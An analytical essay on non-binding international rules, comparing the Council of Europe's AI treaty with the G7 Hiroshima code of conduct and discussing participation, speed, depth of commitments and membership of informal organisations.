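# Non-binding rules in international technology policy: do they widen or narrow who shapes them?

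## What non-binding instruments are, and what it means to shape a rule

A non-binding instrument is a text, such as a code, a declaration or a set of principles, that its parties do not intend to create legal obligations. Governments, companies and expert groups use such texts to set rules for banks, the internet, outer space, state conduct in cyberspace and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters argue that non-binding texts bring agreement sooner and include parties that treaty-making leaves out. Critics argue that they let a few governments and firms choose whom they negotiate with, while everyone else has to live with the result. The two sides disagree about whether non-binding rules widen or narrow the group that shapes them. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because they are counting different things.

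Two recent texts on AI show how much the number of parties that negotiate a text can differ from the number that adopt it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has produced a treaty on AI. The organisation says all its members, the European Union and 11 other states negotiated for two years, with companies, civil society groups and academics as observers. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatures and one ratification (the act by which a party accepts a treaty as binding), from the European Union.

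The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, instead agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. A "Friends Group" of supporting governments followed in May 2024, after the G7 had fixed the text, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The code has about three times as many supporters as the treaty has signatures, although far fewer governments agreed its wording.

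### When a text is non-binding

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that clarifies and codifies international law, is working on a definition of non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), presented on behalf of the commission's drafting committee, gives a draft definition with three elements: the agreement is in writing; its participants are states, international organisations or both; and "as such" it creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a non-binding agreement may count as evidence of how states interpret an existing treaty, and a country's own law may attach consequences to it.

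Whether an instrument is binding depends on what the participants jointly intended. The committee regards an explicit statement that the text is not legally binding as "normally sufficient" to settle the point, but does not call it conclusive, because other clauses may contradict it. If the text does not address the point, a lawyer has to weigh all the indications together, including how the participants behaved afterwards. The title does not settle it either, since a "memorandum of understanding" may be a treaty.

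Fife also reports that some members raised the difficulty that participants who join an agreement later may not share the intention of those who negotiated it. This is a problem of interpretation for lawyers, but it also shows that signing up to a rule is different from writing it.

The committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition, so promises that AI companies make to governments fall outside it, even when they appear in the same document as promises by states. The broader term "non-binding instrument" includes these company promises. In this usage, a voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no law requires it to make or keep.

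Writers often call all of this "soft law". Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law* that scholars have used the concept for years without agreeing on it. A workable definition is rules that are weaker than full law in at least one respect, and the most widely used account distinguishes three.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes legal rules along three dimensions, each a matter of degree that can vary independently of the others.

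*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. If a state breaks a binding rule, an injured state can make a legal claim and seek reparation. If the text is non-binding, the injured state can only appeal to shared norms and use political pressure.

*Precision* is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly", because under the second rule someone must later judge what counts as reckless.

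*Delegation* is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, resolve disputes or make further rules.

In a common shorthand, a capital letter (O, P or D) marks a high level, a small letter a moderate one and a dash a low one, which need not mean none. Abbott and colleagues give examples of all eight combinations of high and low, although delegation is at most moderate in the examples where obligation is weak.

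| Shorthand | Character of the arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| {O, P, D} | Binding and precise, with strong third-party authority | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPs) |
| {O, –, D} | Binding but general, with a court to work out the details | Original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
| {O, P, –} | Binding and precise, with little third-party authority | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 |
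| {–, P, d} | Non-binding but detailed, with some administrative authority | Agenda 21, the 1992 programme on environment and development |
| {O, –, –} | Binding but general, with little third-party authority | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 |
| {–, –, d} | Non-binding and general, with some administrative authority | High Commissioner on National Minorities at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe |
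| {–, P, –} | Non-binding but precise | Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 |
| {–, –, –} | Low on all three | The Group of 7 |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to how "legal" an arrangement is. A binding treaty can demand very little. For example, the 1990s framework convention on climate change requires parties to limit emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. Agenda 21, by contrast, is non-binding but very detailed.

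Arrangements can also become more precise or more binding over time. The ozone rules began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention and acquired precise limits two years later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, and a later covenant turned much of its content into binding law. The process by which a non-binding text acquires legal force is called hardening. It makes early participation more important, since a party that took no part in a declaration may later find its wording in a treaty or statute.

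Abbott and colleagues define legalization by the characteristics of rules and procedures. Their definition leaves out the rules' content, their strictness and whether anyone complies. The scheme also has no dimension for who took part in making the rules. An instrument coded {–, P, –}, meaning high precision but low obligation and delegation, could come from three governments in a private meeting or from a conference open to the whole world. Low obligation alone is therefore not evidence of wide or narrow participation.

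### Informality in output, process and actors

*The Exercise of Public Authority through Informal International Lawmaking* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2011) comes closer to addressing participation. It identifies three areas in which a group of public authorities may have done without the usual formalities.

Informality in *output* means that cooperation produces something like a guideline, a standard or a declaration instead of a treaty or another traditional source of law. Informality in *process* means that officials meet in a loose network or forum, such as the G20 or the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, instead of a traditional organisation like the United Nations. Informality in *actors* means that the participants are regulators, agencies, provinces or cities. The law of treaties presumes that heads of state, foreign ministers and a few other officials can bind a state, but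 not that a food safety authority can.

Pauwelyn and colleagues use the term "informal international lawmaking" when any one of the three is present. Private actors may take part, but cooperation among private actors alone does not count.

The three do not always occur together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a formal organisation, but it hosts a good deal of informal lawmaking, and some of its output, such as its guidelines for multinational enterprises, is non-binding. The reverse can happen when an American agency makes an agreement with its foreign counterpart. The negotiators are not diplomats, but United States law treats the result as an international agreement if it meets the usual criteria. France does not regard comparable arrangements between ministries as international agreements. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical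 standards for the internet, is an informal venue with detailed rules of procedure.

Output informality is also not quite the same as having no legal force. Britain uses the term "memorandum of understanding" for commitments that it considers non-binding and does not usually publish. The United Nations, however, regards such memoranda as binding and registers any that a party submits.

Each kind of informality removes a different check on who gets a say. If the output is informal, it may not need the parliamentary vote that a treaty would. An informal venue has no founding treaty to define its membership, and informal actors may bypass the foreign ministry. Removing a check can let in people whom diplomacy used to exclude, such as engineers or bank supervisors. It can also let whoever called the meeting decide who attends. To tell which has happened, one has to trace a text from the first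 invitation to its use.

### Six steps of participation

"Taking part" in a rule can mean at least six things:

1. **Invitation.** Someone decides who may attend, and whether as a full member or as an observer.
2. **Agenda.** Participants settle which problems the text will address and which it will leave alone.
3. **Drafting.** Someone writes the words and chooses between rival versions.
4. **Decision.** Those with a vote or a veto accept, amend or reject the draft.
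5. **Signature.** Governments, companies or groups put their names to the finished text.
6. **Implementation.** Those whom the rule affects carry it out, interpret it and bear its costs.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows why it helps to keep the steps separate, even in a formal and binding process. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* describes how civil society groups attended every meeting of an earlier expert group for two years and contributed suggestions. That group's final report set out the basic elements of a future treaty. The committee that then negotiated the treaty still admitted observers to its plenary meetings, but it gave the drafting to a smaller group and barred observers from it.

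Minutes of the Council of Europe record that observers complained of "having been excluded" and asked for at least a silent seat in the drafting group. Civil society organisations repeated the complaint in a July 2023 letter, which EDRi published in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). They objected that the group also excluded participants from the Council of Europe itself, and minutes of the Council of Europe (2023) mention a separate meeting in October for national delegations without a place in the group. An invitation to the plenary therefore did not guarantee a role in the drafting, even for governments.

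*Shaping* a rule means influencing its content before the text is fixed, whether by setting the agenda, drafting the text or taking part in the decision. An invitation makes shaping possible but does not amount to it, since an observer may attend every plenary without changing anything. *Endorsing* a rule means signing or supporting a text that others have already written. Someone who helps draft a text and later signs it has also shaped the rule.

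A *rule-taker* is a state, company or group that must in practice follow a rule it had no part in shaping. It need not have signed anything. For example, drug regulators and manufacturers in the International Conference on Harmonization write technical guidelines for approving medicines, and Pauwelyn and colleagues note that many countries outside the body apply them. By contrast, a government that freely signs a code it could ignore without consequences is an endorser but not a rule-taker.

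The boundary at "before the text is fixed" is less sharp for vague texts than for precise ones. Abbott and colleagues point out that where international courts and agencies are weak, interpretation of an imprecise rule falls mostly to the actors it governs. If a code tells companies to test their products "appropriately", much of its content is settled during implementation, when even a company that never saw the draft can decide what the word means for its own products. A vague code may therefore leave considerable influence to those it addresses. It leaves much less to the people it should protect, because they do not interpret it.

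### Reach and inclusion

*Reach* is how many parties sign or follow a rule, so it concerns the signature and implementation stages. *Inclusion* is how many kinds of affected parties take part in shaping the rule, by setting the agenda, drafting the text and making the decision. If ten more governments with the same interests sign a rule, its reach grows by ten, but its inclusion may not grow at all, even if they also join the drafting.

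If three states draft a code on satellite traffic and a hundred states sign it, including those three, its reach is a hundred states but its inclusion is low, because the other ninety-seven only endorsed it. If all three drafters can launch satellites, then countries that depend on satellites but can't launch them had no part in shaping the code.

The three may have written the code with the others in mind, since a code that nobody signs achieves little. A drafter who needs a particular government's signature will try to guess what that government can accept. A government's influence therefore depends on how much the drafters need it to sign. A large country whose absence would embarrass them has some influence, but a small one that nobody would miss has none, and neither can put forward an idea that the drafters had not thought of. If, however, the drafters circulated the code and accepted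 amendments before they closed the text, some of the ninety-seven took part in the decision and the code's inclusion was higher than the story suggests.

If every state negotiates a treaty but only twenty ratify it, inclusion among states is as high as it can be, but the treaty's reach is only twenty states. Most of the states that shaped the rule are not bound by it. This may be a problem in itself, because they may have weakened the text that now binds the other twenty. Participation by every state also does not show that they all had equal influence, or that companies and citizens had any.

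The two AI texts resemble these inventions, with complications in both cases. Of the 11 states from outside the Council of Europe that negotiated its treaty, six had not signed by October 2026: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. But counting signatures understates the treaty's potential reach. The European Union counts as one signatory, yet its declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database extends the treaty, within the Union's powers, to the territories where EU law applies. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, members of the Friends Group support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process. That is much less than following the Hiroshima code, so counting members overstates the code's reach.

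Inclusion is harder to measure than reach because it requires judging who is affected and which differences between them matter. A rule on AI affects developers, their customers, workers, and the people a system makes decisions about. Careful observers could divide these groups differently and so disagree about whether a process was inclusive. Counting signatures avoids that disagreement but doesn't show how the text came about.

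### Clubs, policy communities and multistakeholder forums

Non-binding rules tend to come from three kinds of setting, each with a different way of admitting participants. A *club*, such as the G7, controls its own membership, and its members write the rules among themselves. A newcomer needs an invitation.

A *policy community* is a small network of officials and specialists who work on one issue and share assumptions about it, so access depends on recognised expertise. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, describe such networks as having looser boundaries and less stable membership than informal organisations, although many accounts treat them as stable. The same people may dominate an issue for years even if no one keeps a membership list.

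In a *multistakeholder forum*, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts take part together. In the Kimberley Process, for example, states work with the diamond trade and non-governmental organisations to keep conflict diamonds off the market. Admission is broader than in a club, but participants may or may not have a say in the decision.

### The case for widening and the case for narrowing

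Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, argues that soft law promises more inclusive rule-making because only states can be party to treaties, while soft law-making more easily involves non-governmental organisations, social movements, companies and individuals. Guruparan implicitly assumes that those who take part also affect the text.

Guruparan's main example supports that premise to some degree. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do to prevent and address human-rights harms, emerged from consultations in many jurisdictions and all the UN's regional groups. Guruparan also credits the non-binding approach with encouraging more states and businesses to take part. But binding rules can involve consultation too. In later talks on a binding treaty on the same subject, accredited non-governmental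 organisations could comment on draft provisions after states, intergovernmental organisations and national human rights institutions had spoken. When the European Union prepared binding rules for companies, its survey drew more than 400,000 responses. All these participants could comment before the text was final, but presumably far fewer wrote any of it.

The pessimistic thesis also has several steps. Whoever starts an informal process can choose the participants, because no treaty or charter says who must be there. Those participants write a text that suits them, and outsiders follow it because markets, customers or funders expect them to. Pauwelyn and colleagues report that critics see favouring the powerful as one reason for informal lawmaking, but they neither endorse nor reject the charge. Carlson and Koremenos provide some evidence for it in a chapter of the volume that Westerwinter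 and colleagues introduce. They report that absolute monarchies choose informal arrangements with one another because secrecy maximises the private benefits to their leaders. Yet Westerwinter and colleagues also observe that weak players, as well as strong ones, use informal settings to get around formal structures that disadvantage them, so informality may serve whoever is losing under the existing rules.

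The Council of Europe's treaty complicates both sides' arguments. States shut observers out of the drafting of a binding text, which undermines the assumption that formal lawmaking protects participation. But the sequence gives the optimists some support, because observers were admitted while the expert group prepared a non-binding report and were excluded when governments began to write obligations for themselves. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that the United States had asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. One treaty cannot establish a pattern, but this one fits the idea that governments accept observers more readily when less is at stake. If that is right, the openness of soft law depends on its weakness, and making it binding could shut observers out.

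Both theses can be true, since non-binding instruments may widen participation at the invitation and signature steps and narrow it at drafting. The Hiroshima code fits this pattern for governments. Dozens could join, but only after seven countries and their partners had settled the wording. The opposite can also happen, when drafting of a standard is open but only a few large companies can afford to implement it.

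Even if everyone said which step they meant, some disagreement would remain, because "wider" and "narrower" need a point of comparison. The ninety-seven late signatories of the satellite code are worse off than they would have been with a treaty that all states negotiated. But they may be slightly better off than they would have been with three separate national laws that affected every foreign operator and gave no one else a text to sign or refuse.

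## Does a non-binding text speed up agreement?

Much of the case for non-binding texts rests on speed. If governments can settle a rule in months, they may attract parties that would never ratify a treaty. The argument has four steps:

1. A binding text carries a sovereignty cost, which is the freedom of action a state gives up by accepting a rule. It often also needs ratification, which takes time and can fail.
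2. A non-binding text lowers the sovereignty cost and usually avoids ratification.
3. A state joins when it expects to gain more than it gives up.
4. So more states join a non-binding text, and they join sooner.

The conclusion follows only if joining is still beneficial when the text is non-binding. If a non-binding promise is easier to make but also achieves little, it may bring in nobody new. The conclusion also concerns only reach, not inclusion.

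### Why governments avoid treaties

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons governments avoid treaties. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, escape the politics of ratification, settle a matter quickly and quietly, or keep the freedom to change or abandon the deal later. The subject can still be important. Lipson points out that an informal agreement resolved the Cuban missile crisis.

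Countries can follow an agreement without ratifying it. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT II, an agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons, as a binding treaty. President Carter signed it in 1979 but stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Guzman and Meyer recount that both countries still followed its rules for several years, each on condition that the other did.

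But the informal version was less clear than the treaty would have been. According to Lipson, the State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States "would not undercut" the agreement. President Reagan confirmed this only in late May 1982, and left open which parts the country would observe. By the mid-1980s each side was accusing the other of violations.

The time a government saves by skipping ratification depends on its constitution. Guzman and Meyer think writers overstate the obstacle ratification poses, because most governments face no independent legislature that could block a treaty. Authoritarian rulers control their legislatures, and a Westminster government normally has a majority in parliament. Even an American president can often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by seeking simple majorities in both houses or by concluding an agreement alone. Still, some treaties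 have waited in a Senate committee for decades.

A non-binding text also saves a smaller amount of time on administration, because specialist officials can often conclude it without the clearance from other departments that a binding text requires.

When states skip these procedures to sign quickly, they learn less about what their partners will do. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, considers a state that is willing to cooperate but can't tell whether its partner is too or plans to exploit it. A partner that spends political effort on ratification gives some evidence of good faith, because a government planning to cheat would have less reason to bother. Informal agreements save that effort, so they don't provide this evidence.

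### Coordination, loss avoidance and delegation

States often leave important final agreements unenforceable, which large companies rarely do. Guzman and Meyer offer several explanations, three of which relate to the speed of agreement.

The simplest reason to choose a non-binding text is *coordination*. Sometimes states mainly need to agree on the same rule, and once they have, none gains by departing from it. Guzman and Meyer's example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which 27 members harmonise their inspections of ships for safety and pollution. A treaty would do little to improve compliance, so even a small reduction in paperwork can be reason enough to avoid one. States may still disagree about *which* common rule to adopt, and making the text non-binding does not resolve that disagreement.

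*Loss avoidance* concerns agreements that a party may later want to break. When a company breaks a contract, it usually pays damages, so the injured party gains what the offender loses. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, but nobody gains what it lost. Retaliation such as a tariff hurts both sides. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) notes that states could write money damages into their agreements but almost never do.

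A treaty therefore has two effects. It prevents some breaches, and it makes the remaining breaches more costly for the parties taken together. Let *p* be the probability that a treaty would secure compliance where a non-binding text would not, and *B* the joint benefit of securing it. Let *q* be the probability that a party breaks the agreement even if it is a treaty, and *L* the extra joint loss because it was one. In this simplified version, the parties do better with a treaty if

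*pB* > *qL*.

If *p* is 0.2, *B* is 50, *q* is 0.1 and *L* is 80, the treaty's expected benefit is 10 and its expected extra loss is 8, so the parties choose a treaty. If *q* rises to 0.15, the expected loss becomes 12 and they prefer a non-binding text. On this theory, governments sometimes choose soft law because they expect breaches, which is a less favourable explanation for quick agreement than the one supporters usually give.

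Guzman and Meyer use *delegation* to mean leaving one state, or a small group, room to change a rule by openly departing from it and persuading the others to follow, not giving power to a court or agency. They expect states to choose soft law for this purpose if the states doubt that the current rule will suit future circumstances, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and have an obvious leader to follow. A fast-moving technology easily meets the first condition. Because the third condition requires a leader, this flexibility gives states unequal influence over the revised rule.

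### Two AI texts compared by date

The G7's voluntary Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty offer a rough test of whether non-binding texts are agreed faster. G7 leaders called for the Hiroshima process at their May 2023 summit and published the code on 30 October that year. The Council of Europe negotiated its treaty for about two years, and its Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

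| Stage | Council of Europe treaty (binding) | Hiroshima code (non-binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | About spring 2022 | May 2023 |
| Text adopted | 17 May 2024 | 30 October 2023 |
| Time from start to adoption | About 24 months | About 5 months |
| First opportunity for wider support | Signature from 5 September 2024 | Friends Group from May 2024 |
| Legal force | None by October 2026 | None intended |

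The code took roughly a fifth as long as the treaty, but its legal form can't be the only reason. Fifty-eight parties negotiated the treaty, while the seven members of the G7 and the EU negotiated the code. A small group of similar governments would probably have agreed faster on a binding text too. The subjects also differ, since the code gives guidance to companies that develop advanced AI and the treaty places duties on governments.

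The starting dates are also debatable. The treaty's 24 months leave out the earlier expert group's work, and the G7 built its code on principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019. A fairer test would compare binding and non-binding texts negotiated by the same governments on the same subject.

The effect of legal form is easier to see after adoption. Irish Tech News reported that when the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped ratifications would follow quickly. The Dutch Treaty Database records ten signatures on the first day and eleven more by June 2026. But the EU, which signed on the first day, did not ratify until 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), more than 20 months after signing and almost exactly two years after adoption.

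EU ratification required the European Parliament's consent, which passed by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The treaty then enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. If four more parties all ratified on 10 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

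The code needed none of this. Companies could start using it the day it was published, although that doesn't show that they did. So the comparison supports the claim that a non-binding text is available sooner, but gives weaker support to the claim that governments agree on its content sooner.

### The depth objection

An agreement may come quickly because it requires little of its parties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) developed this objection against scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even without much enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones they can easily keep.

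They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds as few as in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music, so she can learn little about the effect of the cuts unless she also considers how difficult the pieces were.

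For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is *depth*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have cut its emissions by 10 per cent anyway, a promise to cut them by 12 per cent has a depth of two percentage points. Depth is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the position when states signed or from a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude.

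They also explain why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two states agree to lower their tariffs from 100 per cent. Each would gain in the short run by secretly keeping its tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cuts become larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The states deter cheating by threatening to raise their tariffs again for some number of periods if cheated.

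With the paper's assumed values, a threat lasting two periods is enough to support a 5 per cent cut, while even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of no more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they illustrate that the more an agreement demands, the more a state must stand to lose by breaking it.

Downs and colleagues were writing about treaties. Their argument extends to soft law only if breaking a non-binding promise harms a state less than breaking a treaty. If so, non-binding texts can sustain only shallower commitments, and states agree on them quickly partly because they are promising to do what they had planned anyway. The assumption is plausible for reputation but weaker for retaliation, since a state can raise its tariffs against a partner that broke an informal deal, just as it can against one that broke a treaty.

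The objection is also weaker when the problem is coordination. A common format for reporting software flaws may be useful even if nobody is tempted to depart from it. A promise to delay a profitable product is different, because each company gains if it alone breaks the promise.

A text can even be shallow because the parties have not really agreed. Lipson describes the Basic Principles Agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972, as so vague that it wrongly suggested the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called these vague elements a "pseudoagreement". Two governments can sign this kind of text quickly because each reads its own position into it.

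### Legal form and substance

Binding texts can also demand little. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, therefore separates three features that people tend to conflate when they call an agreement "soft": whether it is legally binding, how much it demands, and how it provides for monitoring and dealing with breaches. A state can concede on one of these to get more of another.

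One of Raustiala's examples is the 2002 nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and Russia. It was legally binding, and the US Senate and the Russian parliament approved it over the following year. But the White House described it as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced. Compared with those announcements, the treaty had little depth, though it may have added certainty.

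The AI treaty is somewhat similar for the EU, the only party that has ratified it. In a declaration recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU committed to applying the treaty's obligations to private companies by implementing its AI Act, which it had already passed in June 2024. The treaty may make that law harder to weaken later, but it seems to require little new from the EU on private companies.

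The negotiators also let each party choose how to apply the treaty to companies. A party may apply the main obligations to them directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", the option Ukraine chose. This choice lets states give up less sovereignty when they join, although the treaty is still binding.

Non-binding texts might be deep, just as binding ones can be shallow. Guzman and Meyer share Raustiala's view that soft law often changes conduct more than a treaty would. A government that refuses a strict treaty may accept a strict declaration, so its partners can trade legal force for more demanding content. This argument reverses the depth objection, but whether it holds in a given case depends on whether negotiators ask for more or just take the easy agreement.

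*Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) discusses Guzman's more radical position that the choice between hard and soft law hardly matters in itself. On this view, a treaty signals that a promise is very serious, rather like writing it on special red paper, and states can signal this in other ways. Raustiala agrees to some degree. If Guzman is right, the speed argument should be that states agree faster when they commit themselves to less, and that a non-binding form is one way to do so.

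Depth also differs between parties to the same text. Raustiala expects powerful states to shape commitments so that an agreement requires less change from them and more from weaker states. The states that would have to change most are then the least likely to join. A declaration could therefore seem undemanding to its drafters but require major changes from a country that had no say in it.

### Ten states choose whether to join

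In a simple example, ten states have sovereignty costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each would gain 6 by joining a binding text. A state joins only if its gain is greater than its cost. The five states with costs from 1 to 5 join. The sixth stays out because its gain only equals its cost, and the other four stay out because they would lose by joining.

Now make the text non-binding. This halves every state's cost, but it may also reduce what the text achieves. Let *e* be the effect of the non-binding text as a share of the binding one's, so that the gain from joining becomes 6*e*. State *i* joins if

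0.5*i* < 6*e*, or equivalently *i* < 12*e*.

To compare the results, count the conduct of one state under the binding text as 1 unit of effect.

| Text | Effect per member | States that join | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-binding, *e* = 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-binding, *e* = 0.75 | 0.75 | 8 | 6 |
| Non-binding, *e* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Non-binding, *e* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

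All ten states join if the text loses none of its effect, and eight join if it loses a quarter. If it loses half, the same five join as before and each does half as much, so there is no gain from the softer form. More states join only if effect falls by a smaller proportion than cost.

The row for *e* = 0.6 is a problem for supporters of non-binding texts. Seven states join instead of five, which looks like an improvement if you only count signatures, but together they achieve 4.2, less than the five would have achieved under the binding text. The loss comes from the first five states, which would have accepted the stricter rule and now do only 60 per cent as much. If negotiations over a binding text would have failed, however, 4.2 is much better than nothing.

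The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *e* for a real instrument in this way. The model does not include time. It also does not account for who drafted the text, so the table would be the same whether all ten states wrote it or only one did.

### Can a weak text gain strength?

So far *e* has been treated as fixed at signature. Supporters of soft law can reply that *e* may start high or rise later, because governments care about their reputations and copy one another.

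A government known for keeping promises gets more in return for its next one, so it may honour a non-binding text even when doing so is inconvenient. Downs and Jones call reputation the "linchpin" of the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central enforcer. How much reputation can support a non-binding text depends on whether a state has a single reputation or a separate one for each subject and partner, which Guzman and Meyer regard as unsettled. If reputations are separate, a country could ignore a declaration on AI without damaging its credibility on trade. Reputation also puts less pressure on a government whose reputation is already bad, because it has little left to lose.

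Imitation may matter more when a shared rule becomes more useful as others adopt it. Suppose that in the ten-state example, *e* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 for every state that joins. Five states join at first, which raises *e* to 0.75 and makes joining worthwhile for three more. With eight members, *e* is 0.9, and the last two join. The text looked no better than a treaty at first, but it ends up with all ten states and full effect.

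If each new member adds only 0.02, however, the process stops at seven states with *e* at 0.64, and their combined effect is still below that of the original five. Imitation is therefore enough only if governments copy each other's *conduct* and the effect is strong. A government that only copies its neighbours' signatures extends the text's reach but doesn't change *e*.

For the same reason, a high rate of compliance is poor evidence for either side. Putnam explains in *Resurrecting Compliance* that a state that does more than a treaty's minimum can let its conduct worsen without breaking the treaty. Researchers responded to such problems, Putnam writes, by turning from compliance to more direct measures of conduct. For a code on AI, the useful comparison would be between what developers do and what they would have done without the code.

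Supporters also reply that governments can revise a soft text as a technology changes. A treaty that took years to ratify may be out of date by the time it enters into force, and amending it may require another round of ratification. But Guzman and Meyer reject the common claim that soft law is formally easier to amend. If changes to a non-binding text require unanimity, one objector can block them, as under a treaty. They argue that soft law instead makes it easier to change a rule by breaking it.

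Their main example concerns the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which issues non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports. The group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines had long ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States came to see India as a stable democracy and a promising market. In 2005 and 2006 it negotiated a nuclear deal with India without first asking the group, which then had 45 member states, to change the guidelines.

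Congress amended American law in December 2006. Other members of the group criticised the United States for acting alone, but they accepted the change on 6 September 2008. Revising the non-binding rule had taken about three years, longer than negotiators took to write the AI treaty. It is hard to know whether formal renegotiation would have taken longer or failed. The United States had already settled the direction of the change, so the other members mostly had to decide whether to go along. Guzman and Meyer acknowledge that a leader can update a rule more efficiently this way, but that states lose the equal say they would have had in a formal amendment.

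## Who belongs to informal organisations: the membership data

The informal bodies discussed so far range from the G7, with seven states, to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 at the time of the India deal. Arguments about who gets into informal rule-making often rest on a few such famous cases, so the conclusion can depend on which cases are chosen. Westerwinter and colleagues reason more generally that if states turn to informal bodies because agreement among nearly 200 countries is slow and difficult, those bodies should be fairly small clubs of like-minded states. Political scientists have now counted the members of enough informal organisations to test this prediction.

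### What counts as an informal organisation

Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, list 260 informal organisations that states have set up since 1925. They found membership records for 244 of them and coded, year by year up to 2010, which of 195 countries belonged. A body had to pass three tests to get onto the list:

- **States created it.** This leaves out partnerships such as the Global Fund, a health financing body in which governments share control with companies and non-governmental organisations.
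- **It works as an organisation.** It needs its own identity, regular meetings, at least two internal bodies (such as a plenary and an executive committee), stable decision rules and some joint output. The Potsdam Conference of 1945 fails because it was a single event.
- **Its founding text is non-binding.** Some texts say so outright. The charter of the International Energy Forum states that membership "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations". Otherwise the coders checked whether the text uses "should" or "shall", whether states ratified it or registered it with the United Nations, and what lawyers think of it.

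The third test concerns the founding agreement, not what the organisation later produces, so the OECD counts as formal even though some of its guidelines are non-binding. The data therefore cover membership of informal venues, which overlaps with participation in non-binding rules but isn't the same.

Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, use a narrower definition. They exclude any body with a permanent secretariat and require regular meetings of people who can commit a state politically, which includes ministers, ambassadors and central bank governors but not bank supervisors. Their dataset, IIGO 2.0 ("informal intergovernmental organisation"), has only 149 bodies, although it goes back to the Concert of Europe in 1815.

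| | Roger and Rowan | Vabulas and Snidal (IIGO 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal bodies | 260, with membership for 244 | 149 |
| Permanent secretariat | Allowed | Excluded |
| Who may represent a state | Any central government body, including agencies | High-level officials only |
| Membership data | Yearly, to 2010 | One count, in 2017 or when the body ended or became formal |
| Typical size | Median 14 (formal bodies 16), in 2000 | Mean 24 (formal bodies 37) |
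| Share of smaller bodies | Nearly 90% have under 50 members (formal nearly 80%) | 81% have 40 or fewer (formal 72%) |

IIGO 2.0's stricter rule excludes Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) because it has a secretariat in Singapore. Roger and Rowan include APEC because its founding agreement is non-binding. They also count dozens of bodies that coordinate standards in auditing, finance, measurement and similar fields, all of which IIGO 2.0 leaves out. These bodies resemble those that write technical rules, so Roger and Rowan's broader definition is more useful for technology policy. IIGO 2.0 is better suited to summits and security. Security is the main subject of 32% of its bodies but only 4% of formal ones.

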